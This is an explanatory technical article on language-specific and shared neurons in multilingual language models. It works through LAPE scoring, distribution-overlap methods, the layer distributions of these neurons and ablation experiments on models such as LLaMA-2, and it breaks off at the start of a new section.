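# Language-specific neurons and shared meaning in multilingual language models

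## How a multilingual transformer works and what a neuron is

A multilingual language model is one neural network that processes text in many languages with a single set of weights. Its developers train it on a mix of text from all the languages to predict missing or upcoming words. Any division of labour inside the network emerges from this training, because developers do not assign parts of it to particular languages. Researchers report that small sets of neurons respond mainly to one language, and that most of these neurons lie in the first and last layers. They also report, however, that a sentence and its translation produce similar internal representations in the middle layers.

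### The 2019 finding

Google researchers released multilingual BERT, a 12-layer transformer (the network design behind most current language models) trained to fill in missing words in the Wikipedias of 104 languages. Its training included no paired translations and no marker for the input language, and the objective did not reward similar representations for equivalent sentences. Before the neuron studies, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) tested in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* whether a skill the model learned in one language would still carry over to others. They trained the model further on Urdu sentences with labelled parts of speech, then gave it Hindi. It labelled 91% of the Hindi words correctly without having seen any labelled Hindi, even though Urdu uses Arabic script and Hindi uses Devanagari.

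Transfer from English reached 87% for Bulgarian but only 49% for Japanese. The researchers suspected that word order caused the gap, since English and Bulgarian put the verb before the object and Japanese puts it after. Shared vocabulary could not explain the successful transfer. On a task of finding names in text, an English-only BERT scored near zero when the two languages used different scripts, while the multilingual model scored between 40% and 70% even for language pairs with almost no word pieces in common. Wu and Dredze (2019), in *Beto, Bentz, Becas*, found the same kind of transfer across five tasks and 39 languages.

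Pires and colleagues also examined the model's internal representations. They ran 5,000 pairs of translated sentences through the model and averaged each sentence's token vectors into one vector per layer. For English and German, they computed the average difference between the paired vectors, added that same difference to each English sentence's vector, and looked up the nearest German sentence. In most layers above the lowest, this was the correct translation more than half the time. The two languages therefore occupied separate regions, but meanings were arranged similarly within each region. Accuracy dropped in the last few layers, and they thought this might be because predicting a missing word takes more language-specific information. *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?* (2022) also reports that multilingual BERT keeps strong language-specific information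 alongside its cross-lingual representation, and calls this surprising.

How do language-specific parts coexist with shared ones in the same network? And do languages compete for its limited capacity, so that the model gets worse at each one as developers add more (the "curse of multilinguality")?

### One sentence through a decoder

Most recent studies use decoders, which process text from left to right and predict what comes next. For example, "lait" ("milk") is a good continuation of the French fragment "Le chat boit du" ("The cat drinks some").

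The model first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up a vector of d numbers for each token in an embedding matrix, and also encodes the token's position. In the original transformer, d was 512 (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). A token's embedding doesn't depend on context, so if English and French share the token "chat", it starts from the same vector whether it means a cat or a conversation.

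That vector is the start of the token's *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing and only holds the sum of the embedding and all the layers' outputs so far. Information that one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. A signal for "French" from an early layer can therefore persist through the middle of the network alongside information about cats and drinking.

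A model stacks perhaps 12 to 96 or more blocks, and each block contains an *attention* layer and a *feed-forward* layer. Attention moves information between tokens. For token i it computes a weight αᵢⱼ for that token and every earlier token j, then adds up what those tokens supply:

aᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ  (j ≤ i)

Here vⱼ is a vector that the layer computes from token j, and the weights are positive and sum to one. The weights come from dot products between a vector computed from token i and another computed from each token j, with a larger dot product giving token j more weight. Attention computes many such sums in parallel, in units called heads. The vector for "chat" can pick up information from "Le", which suggests the text is French, and the vector for "du" can pick up information from "chat" and "boit". The feed-forward layer then processes each token separately.

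After the last block, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector at "du" into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary covers all the model's languages, so "milk" gets a score too, and nothing in the architecture restricts the output to French. For "lait" to get the highest probability, the final vector has to encode the language as well as the meaning.

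### Neurons and capacity

The neurons are in the feed-forward blocks. In its older form such a block takes a token's vector x and computes act(xW₁)W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of trained weights and act is a simple nonlinear function. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, define a neuron as one column of W₁ followed by that function. Many recent models, LLaMA among them, use a gated version:

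h = (act(xW₁) * xW₃)W₂

The star means entry-by-entry multiplication. For neuron j, the block takes a weighted sum of x using column j of W₁ and passes it through act to get the gate value gⱼ. It takes a second weighted sum of x using column j of W₃ to get uⱼ. The product gⱼuⱼ scales row j of W₂, and the block adds the scaled row to the residual stream. A neuron has an input side, which determines when it responds, and an output side, which determines what it contributes.

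Tang and colleagues count a neuron as *active* when its gate value is above zero. This convention doesn't show whether an active neuron adds its row to the stream or subtracts it, because the factor uⱼ can be negative. It also misses contributions from some inactive neurons, because smooth functions such as GELU, which the multilingual model BLOOM uses, return small negative numbers for mildly negative inputs. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) drops the cut-off and compares the whole distribution of a neuron's values across languages, including negative values.

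Papers count the neurons in a model differently. Tang and colleagues give about 352,000 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, while *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (Kojima, Okimura and colleagues, 2024) gives 1,359,872 for the same model. The larger figure matches a count of every output of every linear map in the layers, including attention. "One percent of the neurons" is therefore almost four times as many units in Kojima, Okimura and colleagues' paper as in Tang and colleagues'.

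*Capacity* means what a model of a given size can store or compute, and it can be measured in several ways. LLaMA-2 7B, for example, has about 7 billion parameters (trained weights), 352,000 feed-forward neurons and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues liken the stream's dimensions to memory or bandwidth, and expect them to be in very high demand. Each feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model together have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. In principle, a model that handles many languages could run short of stream dimensions while still having enough parameters, or the reverse.

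### Why one neuron can do several jobs

Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these *polysemantic*. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer transformer that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A test that compared ordinary Korean and French prose might well label this neuron Korean-specific and miss its other responses.

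The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction, a pattern across many neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three colours in two dimensions. Red is at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2), so the three arrows point to the corners of a triangle. The dot product of a point with the red arrow measures how much red the point contains. Pure green gives −1/2 when it should give zero. This error is called interference, and a function that sets negative values to zero removes it. If no more than two colours ever occur together, each point corresponds to only one mixture. The scheme fails when all three colours are present. For example, a dark red (one third red, no green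 or blue) and a salmon (full red, two thirds each of green and blue) both land on (1/3, 0).

Superposition works when features are *sparse*, meaning that few are active at once. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. With dense features, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that a layer of d neurons can track which of n features are active if the features' directions are well spread, the features switch on at random, and the expected number of active features is at most of order d/log n.

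Language-specific features seem well suited to this kind of packing because most passages are in one language, so features particular to Tamil seldom fire with those particular to Finnish. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also predicts that rare features will end up in superposition, while frequent ones will need directions that overlap less with others. If both points hold, each new language does not use up a separate, fixed share of the model's capacity.

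Feed-forward neurons are still a reasonable place to look for features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues explain that the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives training some incentive to align features with neurons. There is no such incentive for the individual coordinates of the residual stream, because one could rotate all its vectors, adjust the surrounding matrices to match, and get an identical model. Even in feed-forward layers, the incentive doesn't guarantee that each neuron represents a single feature. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) observes that once features outnumber neurons, some neurons have to represent several.

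Neurons can mix features even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average loss is about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss falls to about 0.7, because splitting four cases into two pairs leaves less uncertainty than singling out one. If the four features were four languages, ordinary training would favour a neuron that two languages share.

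### Measuring damage

To find out what a neuron does, researchers disturb it and measure how much worse the model gets. The usual yardstick is the probability that the model gives to real text. The *negative log-likelihood* of a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to it: zero for a certain and correct prediction, and larger the more improbable the token seemed. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the average:

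perplexity = exp( −(1/M) Σ log pₘ )

for a text of M tokens. The lecture notes *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* use base 2 for both the logarithm and the power, which gives the same number. Lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. A rise in average negative log-likelihood from 2.0 to 2.3 takes perplexity from about 7.4 to about 10. Because models cut different languages into tokens differently, a raw comparison of French with Thai perplexity means little, and the change within each language is the safer figure.

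*Ablation* means switching off part of a model, usually by setting its activations to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two kinds of harm that ablation can cause. Deletion removes information that later layers need, and only this kind of harm shows that the component mattered. "Spoofing" inserts false or contradictory information, which can push later layers into states that never occurred in training.

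To measure the effect of spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement value that hurts the model least. They tested attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small on sentences where the model must work out which of two people receives something. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero and 33% as much as the component's mean, so most of the apparent importance under zeroing came from the choice of zero.

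It is unclear how far those figures apply to single neurons, which are often near zero anyway. Zeroing is more of a concern for neurons that respond to one language. The neurons Tang and colleagues select in the largest LLaMA-2 are active on more than half the tokens of at least one language, and zeroing thousands of them at once on text in that language could give the later layers inputs they have rarely received.

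A common alternative to zeroing an activation is *mean-patching*, which replaces it with its average over other inputs. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes this as milder because the component still adds the information common across inputs to the residual stream. In image-recognition networks, however, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeroing was significantly less damaging than using the mean. For language neurons, the effect also depends on which text is averaged. An average over French text preserves a neuron's usual level on French and removes only its variation from token to token, while an average over many languages also changes that level.

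### Three senses of "specific"

A neuron can be active for a language, informative about it, or needed for it. Papers use "language-specific" for all three properties, although a neuron can have one without having another.

Tang and colleagues use activity to identify language-specific neurons. Their score, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), is low when a neuron is active mostly for one or two languages.

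Kojima and colleagues instead measure how well a neuron's output, averaged over a text, predicts whether the text is in a given language, such as French. They keep both the highest- and lowest-scoring neurons, because a neuron whose value reliably drops for French identifies French as well as one whose value reliably rises. A neuron can therefore be informative about French without being especially active for it. A neuron that identifies a language also may not control which language the model produces. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports individual neurons whose scores perfectly separate Arabic from other languages, but no single neuron that controls the output language by itself.

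In the strictest sense, a neuron is specific to a language if it is necessary for processing that language, and only an intervention can test this. Le and Li (2026) write in *CRANE* that "activation does not imply functional necessity." Their method, also called CRANE, selects neurons by their estimated contribution to the model's predictions. They compared it with LAPE by zeroing equally large sets of neurons in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Zeroing LAPE's Vietnamese neurons changed accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test only from 37% to 38%, while zeroing CRANE's reduced it to 22%, no better than guessing among four options. Zeroing the same CRANE neurons also lowered accuracy on an English test from 46% to 35%, so neurons needed for Vietnamese can also be needed for English. The results also depend on the measure used. Tang and colleagues measured perplexity instead of test accuracy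 and found that zeroing LAPE neurons clearly harmed performance in the target language.

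## Activation statistics: finding neurons that respond to one language

Activity is the easiest of these properties to measure. Researchers run ordinary text in each language through the model and count how often each neuron is active. This requires no labelled data or interventions. Tang and colleagues turned these counts into the LAPE score, and later studies have reused it, adapted it or proposed replacements.

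### Computing LAPE

The inputs are 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of seven languages: English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese. For a given neuron and language k, the activation probability pₖ is the fraction of tokens on which the neuron's gate value is above zero. That gives seven numbers per neuron. Dividing each by their sum makes them add up to one:

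p′ₖ = pₖ / (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₇)

LAPE is the entropy of these normalised values, a standard measure of how even a distribution is:

LAPE = −Σₖ p′ₖ log p′ₖ

If only one language activates the neuron, the entropy is zero. If all seven activate it equally often, the entropy is ln 7, or about 1.95 nats.

Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of French tokens, 10% of Spanish tokens and 2% of the tokens in each of the other five languages. The probabilities add up to 0.80, so the normalised values are 0.75 for French, 0.125 for Spanish and 0.025 for each of the rest. French contributes 0.75 × 0.288 = 0.216 to the entropy, Spanish contributes 0.125 × 2.079 = 0.260, and each of the others contributes 0.025 × 3.689 = 0.092. The total is about 0.94 nats. Changing the example shows which neurons get low scores:

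| How often the neuron is active | LAPE (nats) |
|---|---|
| French 60%, Spanish 10%, five others 2% each | 0.94 |
| French 6%, Spanish 1%, five others 0.2% each | 0.94 |
| French 60%, Spanish 60%, five others 2% each | 1.03 |
| French 2%, six others 60% each | 1.82 |
| The same in all seven | 1.95 |

Normalising discards the overall level of activity, so the rarely active neuron in the second row scores as low as the one in the first. Tang and colleagues therefore add a threshold equal to the 95th percentile of all the activation probabilities in the model, which is 0.515 in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. They assign a neuron to each language in which its activation probability is above the threshold, and discard neurons that are not above it in any language. With this threshold, the first neuron in the table would be assigned to French and the third to both French and Spanish, while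 the second would be discarded.

The fourth neuron distinguishes French by being less active on it than on the other languages. LAPE will not select this neuron because its score is close to the maximum, which will be relevant to the later discussion of English.

The last step is to keep the neurons with the lowest 1% of scores. Tang and colleagues chose this cutoff, and it would select neurons even in a model where language made no difference to them. LLaMA-2 70B has 2.29 million feed-forward neurons, so a 1% cutoff selects about 23,000.

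Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, applied LAPE to 21 languages and raised the cut-off from 1% to 5% in one-point steps. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the number of French neurons rose from 269 to 615, 988, 1,376 and 1,786. The count grows by slightly more at each step, so it shows no boundary between language-specific neurons and the rest, and is not a finding in itself. Findings can come from which languages and layers the selected neurons belong to, and from what happens when researchers switch them off.

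### The map of LLaMA-2

In LLaMA-2 70B, Tang and colleagues assign 836 neurons to English and between 4,980 and 6,154 to each of the other six languages. These counts add up to about 34,500, so the 23,000 selected neurons are assigned to an average of 1.5 languages each. The Chinese and Japanese sets overlap by about a quarter, probably because the two languages share characters.

The neurons are unevenly spread over the 80 layers. Layer 2 has about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 have only about 100 each, and each of the last four has more than 1,000. These totals count a shared neuron once for every language it belongs to, so the number of distinct neurons in layer 2 is lower. Tang and colleagues call this distribution a skewed "U". They think the language-specific neurons in the early layers bring different languages into a common representation, and those in the late layers turn that representation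 back into the vocabulary of one language. In support, they report that the similarity between translated sentences shows the opposite pattern, rising quickly in the early layers and falling towards the end.

The totals don't show how the languages differ in the late layers. The counts for French, Spanish and Indonesian peak broadly around layers 58 to 61, with roughly 150 to 210 neurons per layer for each language. Chinese and Japanese have only about 40 to 60 per layer there, but their counts rise steeply at the very end. The last two layers contain 18% of all Chinese neurons and 16% of the Japanese ones, compared with 8% for French and Spanish.

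### Ranking neurons as language detectors

Kojima and colleagues rank neurons by how well their average output on a text predicts its language, which does not require a cut-off at zero. They used 500 texts in each of six languages (English, German, French, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese) and measured prediction quality by *average precision*.

To compute average precision for French, the 3,000 texts are sorted from highest neuron output to lowest. For each French text, we take the fraction of texts up to and including it that are French. The score is the average of these fractions. A neuron whose output is higher on every French text than on any other text scores 1. A neuron unrelated to French scores about 0.17, the share of French texts in the sample. If every French text is at the bottom of the list, the score is about 0.09.

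For each language, Kojima and colleagues keep the top 1,000 and bottom 1,000 neurons in the ranking. The bottom group includes neurons like the fourth one in the table above, which LAPE leaves out. Because every language gets exactly 2,000 neurons, this method can't show that one language has more language-specific neurons than another. The same number is 0.9% of the units in XGLM-564M, a small multilingual model, but 0.15% of those in LLaMA-2 7B.

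They report that any two languages share less than 5% of their neurons. This is true of XGLM-564M, where the largest overlap is 93 neurons out of 2,000, but not of every model they tested. French and Spanish share 168 neurons (8.4%) in the smallest BLOOM model and 140 (7%) in the next size up. Two random sets of 2,000 neurons would share about 18 in XGLM-564M or the smallest BLOOM, which have the same number of units, so an overlap of 93 or 168 is small as a percentage but several times what chance would produce. In LLaMA-2 7B, French and Spanish share only 34 neurons, but chance would produce about three.

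LAPE can give a much larger overlap between languages. Gurgurov and colleagues find that Swedish and Danish share 290 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, more than two-thirds of each language's total. Dutch and Afrikaans share 250. This is partly because Kojima and colleagues tested no pair as close as Swedish and Danish. The two scores also treat shared neurons differently. If a neuron responds equally to French and Spanish and to nothing else, half of the texts at the top of its list are French, so its average precision for French is only about 0.5. Any neuron that responds to French alone will rank above it. LAPE gives the shared neuron only a slightly worse score (1.03 nats against 0.94 in the table) and assigns it to both languages. The low overlap under average precision is therefore partly a result of the ranking method.

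### Neurons that several languages share

LAPE's single label covers neurons that belong to one language and neurons that belong to several. Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, separate them. In their scheme a *specific* neuron passes the activity threshold in exactly one language, a *related* neuron passes it in several languages but not all, and a *general* neuron passes it in every language. They also change the score:

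score = LAPE − λ · maxₖ pₖ

The second term lowers the score of neurons that are often active in at least one language. With λ = 0.341, which a later study computed for Llama-3.1-8B by the same procedure, the score of the first neuron in the table falls from 0.94 to 0.73, while that of the nearly silent one falls only to 0.92. Zhang and colleagues choose λ to keep general neurons out of the lowest 1%.

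They studied ten languages and took the activations from answers to school mathematics problems instead of from Wikipedia. Their main model was MistralMathOctopus, a 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had fine-tuned on mathematics in several languages. Excluding English, they found an average of 613 specific neurons and 2,006 related ones per language, so most of the neurons identified for a language were shared with other languages. When they repeated the selection on a second set of mathematics problems, the overlap was 81% for specific neurons and 92% for related ones, so the selection depends partly on the text even within one subject.

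### Comparing whole distributions

Zhang and colleagues still count a neuron as either active or inactive. The method of *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, which uses the full range of values instead, starts by building a histogram of the gate values with 400 bins for each neuron and language. It then measures how much the histograms of two languages k and m overlap:

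S(k, m) = ∫ min(fₖ(v), fₘ(v)) dv

Here fₖ(v) is the density of the neuron's values v on text in language k. The overlap is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no values in common.

The method then divides the seven languages into two groups, choosing the division that minimizes the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other. If this overlap is below a threshold, the method selects the neuron and labels it with the smaller group. Here too the researchers set how strict the selection is, using a 1% cut-off that gives a threshold of 0.40 in Llama-3.1-8B.

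Suppose a neuron's values lie between 1 and 2 on French text and between 3 and 4 on all other text. It is active on every token of every language, so its LAPE score is 1.95, the maximum. Its French values have zero overlap with its values in any other language, so the new method selects it as a French neuron. The method also finds neurons whose values are negative in every language but lower or higher in one of them, and neurons whose values are negative in one language and positive in the rest.

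The two methods select largely different neurons. On Llama-3.1-8B, with the same seven languages and the same kind of text, LAPE picks 4,587 neurons and the overlap method picks 2,972 single-language neurons. Only 989 are in both sets, which is 22% of LAPE's set and 33% of the overlap method's. Some of LAPE's other neurons may be among the 654 that the overlap method assigns to groups of languages, but even if all 654 were in LAPE's set, the overlap method would still miss most of that set. On SmolLM3-3B, a smaller model, the shared single-language neurons make up almost the same proportions of the two sets.

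LAPE's results also depend on which value in the feed-forward block it uses. It usually uses the gate value gⱼ, which is positive on about a quarter of tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, with large differences between languages. The product gⱼuⱼ, which scales the neuron's output, is positive on almost exactly half of the tokens in every layer. If LAPE uses the product instead, activation probabilities are close to 0.5 for all languages, and nearly every neuron has close to the maximum entropy. The overlap method still separates languages when it uses the product, although less sharply than with the gate value.

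In Llama-3.1-8B, the method associates 403 neurons with Chinese, of which 376 (93.3%) are shared with other languages and 27 are specific to Chinese. Of the shared neurons, 232 are associated with only Chinese and Japanese. The shared percentage is 60% for Japanese and 8.4% for Indonesian. Chinese also has the highest shared percentage in SmolLM3-3B (88.1%) and in Qwen3-4B (83.4%), whose training data contained much more Chinese.

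A label such as "Chinese-specific" describes a contrast with the other languages in the sample. If the researchers had left out Japanese, many of the 232 shared neurons would presumably have counted as Chinese-only, so the count of 27 Chinese-only neurons does not mean that the model has little machinery for Chinese. Indonesian might likewise lose its many single-language neurons if the sample included Malay. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that LAPE, too, defines a neuron's language only relative to the other languages in the sample.

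### Both ends, or mainly the late layers?

The 2024 papers reported language-specific neurons at both ends of the network. Gurgurov and colleagues instead found them mainly in the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and two sizes of Aya-Expanse, a model family that supports 23 languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, the neurons cluster in layers 17 to 28 and peak at 27 and 28. The first half of the network has few, apart from small peaks around layers 3 to 4 and 8 to 9. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture or training data explain why their results differ from the earlier ones.

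They used three times as many languages as Tang and colleagues and a different collection of text, so their choices might also explain it. A closer comparison is possible because *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* also reports LAPE layer by layer, for the same seven languages as Tang and colleagues, with the same 1% cut-off and with Wikipedia text. Adding up the layer counts in the two papers gives these shares:

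| Model | Method | First quarter of layers | Last quarter of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | LAPE | 28% | 40% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | LAPE | 27% | 44% |
| BLOOM 7B (six languages) | LAPE | 0% | 96% |
| SmolLM3-3B | LAPE | 14% | 64% |
| SmolLM3-3B | distribution overlap, one language | 13% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LAPE | 5% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | distribution overlap, one language | 5% | 80% |

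The distribution of LAPE neurons across layers depends on the model. LLaMA-2 7B and Llama-3.1-8B both have 32 layers, but with the same score, cut-off and languages, the share of these neurons in the first quarter of the layers falls from 28% to 5%. The late concentration that Gurgurov and colleagues found is therefore not a result of testing 21 languages. It had already appeared in the 2024 data for BLOOM, whose first four layers contain no LAPE neurons.

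It is less clear which property of the model is responsible. The balance of languages in training does not seem to explain the difference on its own. English made up about 90% of LLaMA-2's training data and 34% of BLOOM's, but Llama-3.1 had about 95% English by Gurgurov and colleagues' estimate, and its language-specific neurons are in late layers like BLOOM's. These models also differ in vocabulary, amount of training data and other respects, and none of the comparisons isolates one of these differences.

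Some of the disagreement is over how to describe similar results. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* describes the layer distributions of both LAPE and its own overlap method as U-shaped. For Llama-3.1-8B, the early peak is mostly a single layer with about 90 neurons, while the peak late layers have around 700 for LAPE and 500 for the overlap method. These numbers agree with those of Gurgurov and colleagues, who describe the same model's language neurons as concentrated in late layers.

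LAPE's activity threshold may also exaggerate the U, but it can't be the main cause. The threshold is one number for the whole model, but neurons in some layers are active more often than in others. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average neuron is active on 38% of tokens in the first layer, less than 20% in much of the middle and 48% in the last. Neurons near the ends therefore pass the threshold more easily, which could produce a U by itself. But the overlap method, which has no such threshold, finds just as few language-specific neurons in the middle of the network.

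The choice between LAPE and average precision seems to make more difference. Kojima and colleagues fit a beta distribution to each language's neurons across the layers. If its first parameter is below 1, the neurons cluster at the start of the network, and if its second is below 1, they cluster at the end. For English, French, Spanish and Chinese, both parameters are below 1 in all three BLOOM models they tested, so the neurons cluster at both ends. LAPE finds BLOOM's language-specific neurons almost entirely in the late layers. This difference may be partly because average precision can select an early neuron whose output is slightly but consistently different for French, even if it is active equally often in every language. The two papers also used BLOOM models of different sizes, and Kojima and colleagues count attention outputs as neurons, which may also contribute.

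Zhang and colleagues more recently found a pattern also seen in studies from 2024. In MistralMathOctopus, the numbers of language-specific and language-related neurons peak in the first layers, fall almost to zero in the middle and peak again later. In the last layer, these two numbers change in opposite directions, while the number of general neurons reaches its maximum, which Zhang and colleagues tentatively attribute to vocabulary that the languages share. They therefore divide the usual late stage into one that prepares the output language and one that produces the tokens. The model's fine-tuning and the mathematical text make these results hard to compare with those for other models.

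Script explains less about where a language's neurons lie than average precision suggests. In LLaMA-2 7B, average precision places French and Spanish neurons mostly towards the end of the network, and Chinese and Japanese neurons at both ends. LAPE does not reproduce this split in the same model, placing 22% of the French neurons and 19% of the Chinese and Japanese ones in the first layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gurgurov and colleagues find that Chinese and Tibetan neurons are the most concentrated in deep layers of all 21 languages, nearly the reverse of the average-precision result.

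Gurgurov and colleagues also report that languages in non-Latin scripts have more language-specific neurons, and suggest that complex writing systems need dedicated ones. With a 1% cut-off, Llama-3.1-8B has 681 neurons for Chinese, 781 for Hindi and 1,492 for Tibetan, against 269 for French and 431 for Danish. The pattern does not hold at a looser cut-off of 5%, where Danish has 3,344 neurons and Chinese has 2,286. Maltese, which uses Latin script, has more than any other language except Tibetan, and Korean has fewer than every Latin-script language except English. The pattern may still apply to the most selective neurons, but the 1% result does not show that languages in non-Latin scripts have more neurons overall.

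### Why English has so few neurons

English has the fewest language-specific neurons in nearly every count. In LLaMA-2 70B, it has 836 LAPE neurons, and the next lowest language has 4,980. In all four models that Gurgurov and colleagues tested, English has the fewest of the 21 languages at every cut-off. Loosening the cut-off from 1% to 5% in Llama-3.1-8B raises the English count only from 61 to 151, while every other language has at least 1,484 at 5%. In MistralMathOctopus, English has 46 specific neurons, compared with an average of 613 for the other nine languages.

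Tang and colleagues think a model trained mainly on English may need fewer neurons to support English. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that English has many neurons, but that the model also uses them for almost all other languages, so the method counts them as general. Their data are consistent with this explanation, since English also has few related neurons (603, compared with an average of 2,006), but they did not test it directly.

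A third explanation, which has more direct evidence, is that English neurons are often the kind that LAPE leaves out. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* identifies 188 neurons that are specific to English alone, and 70% of them have a negative average value on English text. The average across all 188 is 0.05 on English text and 0.69 on text in the other six languages. Most of them, in other words, distinguish English by being inactive on it and active on other languages, like the fourth neuron in the table with English in place of French. For the other six languages, no more than 4% of the single-language neurons have a negative average on their own language. Replacing the English neurons' values with those typical of other languages makes the model much worse at English.

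This accounts for much of the gap but not all of it. With LAPE, the other six languages average 12 times as many neurons as English in Llama-3.1-8B, 15 times as many in SmolLM3-3B and 6 times as many in Qwen3-4B. With the overlap method, counting both single-language and shared neurons, the ratio is between 2.4 and 2.6 in all three models, and English still has the fewest neurons in each.

The training data also seem to matter. About one-third of BLOOM 7B's training data were English, and Tang and colleagues' layer counts for the model add up to 445 LAPE neurons for English, 551 for Vietnamese, 653 for Chinese and 680 for French. English is lowest again, but not by much. Indonesian, with 1.4% of the data, has 2,823. A model trained mostly on English may come to use English as its default, so that its neurons signal departures from English more than English itself. That would fit both the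 quiet English neurons and the smaller gap in BLOOM. Aya-Expanse fits less well. Its developers built it to be multilingual, yet the 8-billion-parameter version has only 55 English neurons at the 1% cut-off, compared with 181 for Dutch, the next lowest language.

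## Switching neurons off and forcing them on

To find out what language-specific neurons do, researchers change the neurons' values while the model runs. They switch neurons off to see which languages the model gets worse at, and force them on to see whether its output changes language.

### Zeroing LAPE neurons in LLaMA-2

Tang and colleagues set each language's LAPE neurons to zero in turn and measured perplexity on all the languages. They used a million tokens of Wikipedia text per language, all from after September 2022, so that the models had not trained on it. In LLaMA-2 7B, perplexity rose sharply mainly on the language whose neurons were off. The main exception was Chinese and Japanese, where switching off either language's neurons also harmed the other language. In BLOOM, Mistral, OPT and Phi-2, switching off a language's neurons also mainly affected that language.

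They also varied the share of neurons that LAPE selects in LLaMA-2 70B, from none to 10%, and switched off the French ones each time. Perplexity rose a great deal in French and also rose in Spanish, but it changed relatively little in the other languages.

Written answers show much more spillover. Tang and colleagues translated a set of general questions into six languages, had LLaMA-2 70B answer them, and asked GPT-4 to score the answers from 1 to 10:

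| Neurons switched off | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 | 4.16 | 4.30 | 2.86 |
| Random | 4.22 | 3.35 | 3.53 | 4.42 | 4.18 | 2.99 |
| French | 2.50 | 2.29 | 3.01 | 3.59 | 3.69 | 2.76 |
| Spanish | 2.57 | 2.01 | 3.14 | 3.34 | 3.51 | 2.56 |
| Vietnamese | 3.19 | 2.49 | 2.74 | 3.59 | 3.93 | 2.74 |
| Indonesian | 3.10 | 2.67 | 3.21 | 2.84 | 3.67 | 2.80 |
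| Chinese | 3.56 | 2.96 | 3.64 | 3.56 | 2.46 | 2.31 |
| Japanese | 3.69 | 3.07 | 3.49 | 3.37 | 3.21 | 1.84 |

Switching off the Chinese neurons lowers the Chinese score from 4.30 to 2.46, while switching off random neurons lowers it only to 4.18. But switching off the Spanish neurons lowers the French score to 2.57, almost as far as switching off the French neurons does (2.50). Switching off the Vietnamese neurons lowers the French and Spanish scores by about a point each, slightly more than it lowers the Vietnamese score.

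In the table, a language loses an average of 1.39 points when its own neurons are off and 0.63 points when another language's neurons are off. The random row shows almost no change on average, and its largest change is 0.26, so the spillover between languages is not just noise in the scoring. The spillover is larger between languages with related scripts, averaging 0.87 points within the Latin-script group and between Chinese and Japanese, compared with 0.42 across those groups. Shared neurons explain some of the spillover, since LAPE assigns each selected neuron to 1.5 languages on average. Errors may also build up in written answers, because the model continues from its own earlier mistakes. The perplexity test avoids this by always giving the model the correct preceding text.

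Tang and colleagues give one example in which they asked a model in Simplified Chinese what a climber feels and sees on the summit of Everest. With the Simplified Chinese neurons off, the model answered in Traditional characters mixed with English sentences and stray Latin letters. The answer still addressed the question, describing the excitement of standing on the summit. Gurgurov and colleagues deactivated neurons progressively and describe a similar effect, in which the model falls back on another language.

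### Deleting rows and columns

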